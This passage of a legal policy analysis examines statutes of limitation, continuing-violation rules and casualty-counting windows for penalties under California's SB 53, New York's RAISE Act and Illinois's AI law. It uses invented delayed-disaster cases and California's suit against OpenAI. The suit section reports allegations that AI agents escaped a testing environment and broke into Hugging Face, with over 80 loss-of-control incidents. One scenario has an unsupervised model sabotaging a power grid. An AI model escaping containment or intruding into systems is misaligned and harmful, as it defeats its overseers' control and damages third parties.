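The one-year limit is the most natural choice, because legislators called the payment a civil penalty and it compensates nobody. California courts look at what a payment is for when deciding which limit applies. In *Murphy v. Kenneth Cole Productions* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that the extra hour of pay employers owe for a missed meal break is a wage, not a penalty, so workers had three years to sue instead of one.

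The attorney general could argue for a three-year limit. Some California appeals courts have applied the one-year limit only to penalties that a judge must impose, and SB 53 lets the judge choose the amount. But under SB 53, a developer that commits a violation "shall be subject to" a penalty, which sounds mandatory, so a careful prosecutor would assume the limit is one year.

The Unfair Competition Law offers a partial way around this. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the law's four-year period applies even if the other statute has a shorter limit. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so this option should remain available. But the usual penalty under the Unfair Competition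 Law is at most $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to collect the maximum SB 53 allows for one.

### When time limits bind the state

Under an old English doctrine, time limits for filing suit did not bind the king. American governments inherited this immunity, and a state that still has it can sue after an ordinary limitation period has expired, unless its legislature has agreed to be bound.

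California has mostly given up the immunity. Section 345 of its Code of Civil Procedure applies the usual limits to suits by the state "in the same manner as to actions by private parties". The attorney general therefore can't use the immunity to avoid the one-year limit.

New York has also agreed to time limits, at least for many suits, because its civil practice code, the CPLR, sets periods for the attorney general by name. Section 215 gives private people one year to sue for a penalty that they get to share, and lets the state sue within three years if nobody does. No private person can sue for a RAISE Act penalty, so section 214, which gives three years for other statutory penalties, fits better. New York courts normally start the time when the violation is complete, even if nobody knows about it. A separate law gives the attorney general six years to sue a business for repeated or persistent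 illegality, but it mainly provides for court orders and repayment, and probably wouldn't revive an expired RAISE Act penalty.

Illinois law is less certain. Section 13-202 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure sets a two-year limit on suits for "a statutory penalty". But in *City of Shelbyville v. Shelbyville Restorium* (1983), the Illinois Supreme Court held that general limitation periods don't bind a public body enforcing a public right. In 1989 the court applied the same rule to let school districts sue asbestos manufacturers.

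Enforcing a law against catastrophes looks like a public right. A developer could argue that the state is protecting its own finances, because the penalties go into a fund of the attorney general's office. That argument seems weak, because the penalties' main purpose is to make developers comply. If the immunity applies, Illinois has no deadline to seek penalties, and a developer could face a penalty decades after the violation.

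### The federal refusal to wait for discovery

Congress gives the government five years to seek most federal civil penalties. Under 28 U.S.C. 2462, the period starts when the claim "first accrued". This law doesn't govern state penalties, but the leading decisions on when a government's time limit for seeking penalties should start come from cases under it.

In *3M v. Browner* (1994), the Environmental Protection Agency sought to penalize 3M for importing chemicals without notifying it in advance. Some of the violations were more than five years old when the agency brought its case in 1988. The agency argued that the time limit should start only when it could reasonably have discovered the violations.

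The D.C. Circuit disagreed, explaining that courts had developed the discovery rule largely for people with latent injuries, who have to prove they were injured. The agency had to prove only the violation, so it could have sought a penalty immediately. The judges added that witnesses forget and documents disappear during a long delay, whatever its cause.

This reasoning applies almost exactly to a breach of an AI framework. California doesn't have to prove that the breach hurt anyone, so later deaths don't complete the claim or restart its limitation period.

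In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court extended the point to fraud, where the case for waiting is strongest. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that a mutual fund's managers had secretly let one investor trade in ways they forbade to others. The trading ended in 2002 and the commission sued in 2008. It argued that the five-year limit should run from when it discovered the fraud, because fraud is by nature hidden.

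All nine justices rejected this. They gave several reasons:

- The discovery rule protects victims, who have no reason to go looking for a fraud they don't suspect. Looking for fraud is the commission's job, and it has subpoenas and paid whistleblowers to help.
- A penalty punishes the defendant instead of compensating a victim. The Court quoted an 1805 opinion that it would be "utterly repugnant to the genius of our laws" to allow penalty suits after any length of time.
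- It is hard to establish when a government agency knew something, since one employee may have a document that another employee would need in order to understand it.

The obvious objection to *Gabelli* is that a wrongdoer who hides a violation well enough will never pay a penalty for it. The ruling also assumes that the government can find most violations within the limitations period. Five years may be enough, but one year often won't be. A California court should therefore hesitate before applying *Gabelli* to the one-year limit in section 340(b).

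Determining when an agency discovered a violation seems difficult but manageable. Section 338.1 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state five years to seek certain hazardous waste penalties after the agency bringing the case discovers the facts. A developer would cite that section to argue that legislators add a discovery rule to a penalty when they want one, but didn't add one to SB 53. But California courts apply discovery rules more generously than federal courts do, and they might not accept this argument.

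Even under a discovery rule, the deadline would not necessarily depend on when the deaths occurred. If an employee told the attorney general about the skipped test in March 2027, the state would have discovered the violation then. With a one-year limit, its claim would expire in March 2028, even if the first victim did not fall ill until 2030.

### Claims that expire before the threshold

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model gives help with toxins before selling it. On January 15, 2027, it sells a model without running the test and publishes a statement that it did. A poisoner uses the model and releases a toxin in June 2027. The developer learns on July 1 that its model helped and that the first victim has died, but reports nothing. The 51st victim dies on March 1, 2029, and the developer learns of the death that day. To keep the count simple, every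 victim dies within days of falling ill.

When a report was due depends on whether the risk "materializes" when the harmful event occurs (the event reading) or only when the 51st casualty does (the count reading). The table gives the last month in which each state could sue if its ordinary time limit applies and runs from the violation.

| Violation | California, 1 year | Illinois, 2 years | New York, 3 years |
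|---|---|---|---|
| Framework breach, January 2027 | January 2028 | Probably no violation yet | January 2030 |
| False statement, January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| No report, event reading, due July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| No report, count reading, due March 2029 | March 2030 | March 2031 | March 2032 |

When the threshold is crossed, New York can still bring every claim. California's deadline for penalty claims over the framework breach and the false statement passed more than a year earlier. The state could still sue over both under its Unfair Competition Law until January 2031, but for a much lower penalty.

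The Illinois entry for the framework breach is based on the law's start dates, since large developers there don't have to write and follow a framework until January 1, 2028. The state could argue that a developer with a framework "of its own" in 2027 could breach it, but it's hard to penalize a company for breaking a promise that the law didn't yet require it to keep.

The event reading of "materialization" requires an earlier report, which is better for public safety, but it also means that California's deadline to seek a penalty for not reporting passes eight months before the 51st death. On the count reading, the state still has a year. A developer sued in 2029 might therefore argue that it should have reported in 2027, so the state sued too late. The attorney general, who would normally want the event reading, would have to argue for the count reading to save the claim.

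### Whether silence is a new violation every day

The state could avoid the problem if each day without a report were a new violation. It could then sue in 2029 over the previous year's failure to report, much as a customer can sue over recent overcharges but not old ones.

SB 53 sets the maximum penalty "per violation" and doesn't say whether penalties accrue daily. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a developer that doesn't file its annual disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day of delay, but the section on unreported incidents has no daily amount.

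*Toussie v. United States* (1970), a Supreme Court case about the military draft, also favors the developer. Robert Toussie had to register within five days of turning 18 and never did. The government prosecuted him after the five-year limit had passed, arguing that he committed the offense anew each day he remained unregistered. The Court held that the offense was complete when the five days ended. It said a crime should be treated as continuing only if the statute's words or the nature of the crime clearly require it. Congress responded by giving prosecutors more time in draft cases.

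The Toxic Substances Control Act, by contrast, makes each day that a violation continues a separate violation. This wording mattered in 2004, when the Environmental Protection Agency pursued DuPont for not reporting what it had learned in 1981 about PFOA. Under *3M v. Browner*, which concerned the same Act, the claim would have been about 18 years late unless the duty to report was a continuing one. DuPont settled, so no court decided whether it was.

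The size of the penalty is another reason to doubt a daily rule under SB 53. The developer in the example was silent for 594 days between the July 2027 deadline and the 51st death. At $1 million a day, the maximum would be $594 million. Lawmakers had cut the penalty to a tenth of its original size, so a maximum that high is hard to infer from the law. The attorney general could cite SB 53's instruction to interpret it liberally, but a court would probably want clearer wording.

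Some breaches of a framework are easier to treat as continuing, depending on what the developer promised. A developer that skips a test due before a model goes on sale breaks its promise once, on the day sales begin. But if it promised to monitor users' requests for as long as the model is available, it breaks that promise again whenever it fails to monitor them. Similarly, a developer that never sends its quarterly risk summaries misses a new deadline every three months, and each missed summary has its own limitation period.

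### Keeping a claim alive

A state that already suspects a violation can ask the developer for a tolling agreement, a contract in which the developer agrees not to count a certain period toward the time limit. Companies often sign to avoid an immediate lawsuit. California requires the agreement to be in writing and limits each one to four extra years, though the parties can renew it. Tolling agreements work well during a long investigation of a known incident, but they don't help when nobody has yet connected a disease to a model.

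The doctrine of fraudulent concealment could help by suspending the time limit while a defendant hides a wrong. *Gabelli* did not rule on the doctrine, because the commission had stopped relying on it earlier in the case. Forged test results or deleted logs would be good grounds for invoking it. Silence usually isn't enough unless the defendant had a duty to speak, but a developer with a reportable incident has that duty. If its silence counted as concealment, however, the time limit would be suspended for every unreported incident, and a court may decide that the legislature would have written such a large exception into the law if it had wanted one.

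A legislature could also start the limitation period for penalties at the crossing date. In the example, California would then have until March 2030 to sue over the skipped test. This rule would give the state time to investigate once it had a serious reason to. But it would need some limits of its own:

- The breach should have contributed to the deaths. Otherwise the state could use a catastrophe in 2039 to punish an unrelated paperwork error from 2027.
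- There should be a final cutoff, perhaps 20 years after the violation, because a crossing date may come very late or never.
- Developers would have to keep records for just as long. The five-year rule for unredacted documents would let them destroy the evidence before the state could use it.

The date the harm crosses the threshold also depends on the counting rule, so the two sides would argue about excess deaths or latency before they could establish whether the suit was on time. Starting the period when the attorney general learns of the violation, as in the hazardous waste law, would avoid that argument. It may be best to let the state sue within a few years of the later of the two dates, up to the final cutoff.

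### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A state official said the attack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold.

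The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs that they had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and didn't follow its own internal policies. These allegations resemble two SB 53 violations, making false statements and breaching a framework, neither of which requires a death or injury. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

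| Legal ground | What the state can get | Time limit | Effect here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Court orders, repayment, and up to $2,500 per violation | 4 years | Conduct since November 2022 is in time |
| Public nuisance | An order to end the nuisance | None in most suits by public bodies | No deadline |
| SB 53, if the state adds it | Up to $1 million per violation | Probably 1 year | The law took effect in January 2026 |

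The state wants the $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the more than 80 times OpenAI says it lost control of agents during testing counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only a little over $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

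Public nuisance is probably the most useful claim for harm that comes late. Under California's Civil Code, no lapse of time can legalize a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from houses built before 1951, because they or their predecessors had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. The money was for removing the paint, not for treating children it had already poisoned. In an AI case, the state could use this claim to make a developer fix a danger that still exists, but it would be much less useful for people harmed years earlier.

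The suit also tests the assumption in *Gabelli* that a government can find violations by investigating. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the incidents. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office. If the complaint is accurate, the state doesn't know when many of the incidents happened, so it can't tell which SB 53 claims are about to expire.

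A one-year limit would give the state until July 2027 to seek SB 53 penalties for the Hugging Face attack. It may have longer, since California courts often treat a claim added to a pending lawsuit as filed when the lawsuit began, if the claim rests on the same facts. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. If the one-year limit applies, the attorney general has until early February 2027 to seek a penalty over that release.

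## Three delayed disasters counted under each rule

A penalty deadline that starts at the crossing date works only if the state and the developer can agree on that date. Three invented cases, with illustrative numbers, show how far apart their dates could be.

1. Terrorists use a model's expert help to release a virus. Officials have confirmed 3 deaths by day 30 and 40 by day 60, and the 51st victim dies on day 66. After a year, statisticians estimate 400 excess deaths.
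2. A model with no human oversight breaks into a power company's network and changes settings that wear out its equipment. Replacement parts take years to arrive, so the damage continues at $15 million a month and passes $1 billion in month 67.
3. A poisoner uses a model's help to release a toxic compound, and 2,000 people breathe it in on one day. It eventually kills 80 of them, at four a year from year 15. The 51st dies in year 27, the thirteenth year of deaths.

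Applying every rule requires a few more assumptions. Each victim of the virus catches it 21 days before dying and gets a diagnosis 10 days before dying. Doctors diagnose each victim of the toxic release two years before death, and almost nobody gets the disease from another cause. The power company finds new damage at yearly inspections.

### The crossing dates

This table counts only deaths and excludes people who fall seriously ill but survive, to isolate the effect of the dates. Both fixed windows start on the day of the release or the intrusion.

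| Counting rule | Outbreak | Power company | Toxic release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window | Never (3 deaths) | Never ($15 million) | Never (0 deaths) |
| One-year window | Day 66 | Never ($180 million) | Never (0 deaths) |
| Each loss dated to exposure | Day 45 | Day of the intrusion | Day of the release |
| Each loss dated to diagnosis | Day 56 | Month 72 | Year 25 |
| Expected harm | About day 30 | Month 12 | Soon after the release, if experts know the risk |
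| No window | Day 66 | Month 67 | Year 27 |

The 30-day window excludes all three disasters, and the one-year window includes only the outbreak.

Counting from exposure gives very early dates, but nobody can work them out at the time. Doctors can't tell on day 45 which infected people will die, so they can identify day 45 as the date only on day 66, after the 51st death. The wait for the toxic release is 27 years. A regulator could avoid the wait by counting all 2,000 people who breathed the compound, but 1,920 of them never die of it.

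If losses are dated to diagnosis, those from both diseases count earlier and those from the equipment damage count later. Inspectors find a total of $900 million in equipment damage in month 60 and $1.08 billion in month 72, five months after the damage passed the threshold.

Including serious illness would change the result for the outbreak much more than using any of the diagnosis dates does. Suppose four people fall seriously ill and recover for every one who dies. Deaths double about every eight days between day 30 and day 60, so doctors would diagnose the 51st serious case around day 35, a month before the 51st death.

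The estimate of 400 excess deaths comes too late to trigger a timely report, but it can later change the date when the toll is judged to have passed 50. If officials have confirmed only 130 deaths by the end of the year, they have probably missed about two in three. If they missed the same share from the start, the true toll passed 50 around day 50, when the confirmed count was about 17.

### When a report would be due

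Suppose the developer already knows that its model was involved and learns of each illness, death and inspection result the day it occurs. The due date then depends mainly on whether a catastrophic risk "materializes" with the harmful event or with the 51st casualty. Where the table gives two days, the earlier applies in New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours, and the later in California, which allows 15 days.

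| Case | Event reading | Count reading, with serious injuries | Count reading, deaths or damage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak, first diagnosis on day 14 | Day 17 or 29 | About day 38 or 50 | Day 69 or 81 |
| Power company | Just after the month 12 inspection | No injuries | Just after the month 72 inspection |
| Toxic release | Year 13 | Year 25 | Year 27 |

For the toxic release, a report in year 13 would come before any of the 80 deaths, while a report in year 27 would come after 51 of them. If the developer learned of its model's role only in year 30, the report would be due that year under either reading.

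Under the count reading, a 30-day counting window would require no report in any of the three cases, and a one-year window would require one only for the outbreak.

Writing a time window into the definition of catastrophic risk would also affect the tests that developers run before release. If only deaths within a year counted, a model that could help someone make a slow-acting carcinogen might pose no catastrophic risk under the definition, however many people the carcinogen would eventually kill. The developer could then leave that risk out of its safety framework. A legislature that wants a window should therefore probably apply it only to harm that has already happened, and set no time limit on forecasts of future harm.

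### The two periods in an expected-harm threshold

An expected-harm count adds the harm experts predict to the harm that has already happened. For the toxic release, a 4% risk of death among 2,000 people gives 80 expected deaths. For the power company, engineers at the first inspection could add five more years of predicted damage to the $180 million so far, for a total of $1.08 billion.

A threshold for expected harm needs to specify both the period in which the dangerous event might happen and the period after it in which the resulting deaths count. Published proposals often specify only the first, and some specify neither.

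*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests limiting how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Its sample threshold has no time period, but the thresholds it cites from other industries do, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour in American aviation. However, a flight-hour measures how long the plane is at risk, and doesn't determine whether to count a passenger who dies of injuries two years later.

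*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a yearly total. It multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The formula has no limit on how long after an attack the harm may occur. For biological weapons, the paper gives neither the number of attacks nor the harm per attack, so it has no expected number of casualties.

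Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative estimate of $67.9 billion a year in extra harm from cyberattacks if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. About 73% of that comes from routine crimes such as phishing. They point out that this is a yearly total, while the $1 billion in SB 53 has to come from a single incident. The total can be far above $1 billion even if no single attack comes close. The power company's losses from one intrusion, however, eventually pass $1 billion but would never pass a limit of $1 billion a year.

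Some published definitions of severe harm set large numerical thresholds but no time limit. OpenAI's, for example, is thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this definition for being vague and having no probabilities attached.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to judge the severity of AI risks over a five-year horizon, with catastrophe meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If a legislature counted only harm that occurred within five years, the outbreak would cross the threshold, the power company's total would stop at $900 million, and no deaths from the toxic release would count.

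The most complete model comes from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which expects the chance of an accident causing 100 or more deaths, "either immediate or eventual", to be below 1 in 100,000 per year at each site. *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), ONR's guide for its inspectors, says to count deaths in the whole UK population over 100 years. Together these specify both periods, and 100 years would easily include all 80 deaths from the toxic release. The guide warns that advice on the right length is still changing.

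ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 consultation draft, keeps the measure of 100 immediate or eventual deaths but sets no 100-year limit alongside it, so the revised version may be less specific than the current one. ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026).

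ONR uses its target to judge a plant's design before any accident, and the target isn't a legal limit. A legislature that counted expected deaths after a real release would give the estimate more weight than ONR does.

### Choosing what starts the window

When the 30-day window starts at the release, it includes only 3 outbreak deaths and excludes nearly all of them. If it started when each victim was infected, it would include every death, because each victim dies 21 days later.

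A 15-year window that opened at the toxic release would close just as the deaths began. If the window opened at the first diagnosis, in year 13, it would run to year 28 and include the 51st death.

Starting the window at the release favors developers and is easy to administer, since investigators can often establish that date. Starting it at the first diagnosis favors victims, but someone has to find the first case, and an earlier one may turn up later. If a doctor discovered a forgotten case from year 11, the 15-year window would close in year 26, after 48 deaths, and the event would no longer cross the threshold. The developer would then have a reason to look for earlier victims, so that fewer deaths count. A legislature could prevent this by starting the window when officials announce the first case and not moving it afterward.

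Any time window should apply to the date of death, not the date the evidence arrives. With a one-year window, a death in month 11 should still count even if a doctor doesn't connect it to the virus until month 20. Otherwise a slow investigation would lower the number of deaths counted.

### Different lengths for different harms

No short period works for all three cases, and a period long enough for the toxic release would keep the file on an ordinary outbreak open for decades. A legislature could instead set a separate period for each type of harm. Two years for infections, ten for property damage and forty for cancers would include all three disasters. Forty years would still miss about a third of mesotheliomas if they appeared as late as in the cases the World Trade Center program reviewed.

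Setting a different window for each category of harm would lead to disputes over which category applies. When the first patients appear, doctors may not know whether an infection, a poison or something else made them ill, and some viruses cause cancer decades after infection. A developer would argue for the category with the shortest window. Giving unexplained illness the longest window until the regulator knows what it is would be safer, but some developers would then wait years over an event that turns out to be small.

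### Provisional findings

Under the American rule published on eCFR, an event automatically fails to qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission neither makes a finding nor extends its deadline within 90 days.

That default would be wrong for the toxic release, because the 90 days would end more than a decade before the first diagnosis. A statute could let the regulator find that the event has not yet crossed the threshold, and require it to look again every five years or whenever important new evidence appears.

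Provisional findings favor whichever side the later evidence supports. The state can act before the final toll is known, and a developer can ask for a correction if an early estimate was too high. The drawback is that neither the developer nor its insurer can treat the matter as closed, and the state has to keep paying people to review it.

A revised finding shouldn't make an old report late, just as a revised table of onset times shouldn't. If the developer reports in New York on day 69 and a later count of excess deaths moves the crossing date from day 66 to day 50, the report should still count as on time.

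### Certifying projected deaths

An expert body could certify the number of expected deaths soon after a release instead of waiting for people to die. Exposed people could then get screening and treatment earlier. Certification would also discourage developers from choosing the lowest estimate, which is one of the dangers Koessler and colleagues see in risk thresholds.

Experts may get better at this kind of estimate. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the financial losses from a nuclear accident were difficult or even impossible to assess accurately in time. By 2000 it was confident that specialists could assess them, partly because researchers had published suitable models. But those models estimate evacuation costs and property values, not deaths.

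Someone would have to estimate the 4% risk in the toxic case. For radiation, ONR's guide uses an international estimate of a 5.5% risk per sievert, a unit of dose, at fairly low doses. No such estimate exists for a new compound. If the true risk is 4%, more than 50 of the 2,000 people will almost certainly die. If it is 2%, the expected number of deaths is 40, and the chance of more than 50 is only about 5%. An error of a factor of two could therefore reverse the finding, and real errors can be much larger. For a fire at a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, the guide says the amount of plutonium released is uncertain by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

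When an estimate is uncertain, ONR's guide suggests that inspectors count an accident as exceeding the limit if at least half of the likely outcomes are above it. An AI statute could similarly require experts to find it more likely than not that casualties would exceed 50. The guide also tells inspectors not to overlook an accident that would kill 99 people merely because the limit is 100. An expert body could follow that advice by publishing its full range of estimates with its finding.

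Forecasts can also change the outcome. If experts certify the outbreak on day 30 and the government responds quickly, perhaps only 35 people will die, which wouldn't mean the experts were wrong. The $1.08 billion forecast for the power company depends on the damage continuing for five more years. If engineers could repair everything in month 13 for $400 million, the total would be about $600 million and the intrusion would not cross the threshold. A statute would have to specify whether experts should assume a reasonable response.

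Counting forecast deaths could expose developers to consequences for deaths that never happen. How serious this is depends on what a finding leads to. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, according to a press release from the California State Senate, so under the present law an early finding would mostly mean an early report. If a legislature attached compensation or large penalties to the threshold, it would be reasonable to require actual casualties for those and use the forecast only for reporting and medical care. Counting forecast deaths might also affect insurance. When the nuclear commission considered making its threshold easier to meet, a utility official warned that premiums would rise and that insurance could eventually become hard to get.

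### A final cut-off

Even a statute with no other window may need a date after which nobody can add to the count. For the toxic release, a few years' difference in that date decides the result:

| Cut-off | Deaths counted | Diagnoses counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 20 | 24 | 32 |
| End of year 25 | 44 | 52 |
| End of year 30 | 64 | 72 |

With a cut-off at the end of year 25, the event crosses the threshold if the regulator counts diagnoses but not if it counts deaths. Legislators who want a fairly early cut-off should therefore count people when they become seriously ill.

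A cut-off favors developers and their insurers, who can eventually treat a case as closed, and it reduces the cost of storing records. It disadvantages people who fall ill after the cut-off, because their illnesses don't count toward the official toll. They could still sue if the legislature did not apply the cut-off to individual claims.

Developers would also have to keep records until the cut-off. The bill as passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to keep its unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If the developer withdrew the model three years after the toxic release, it could destroy that report in year 8, five years before the first diagnosis. Keeping safety tests and conversation logs for 30 years would be expensive and increase the risk to users' privacy.
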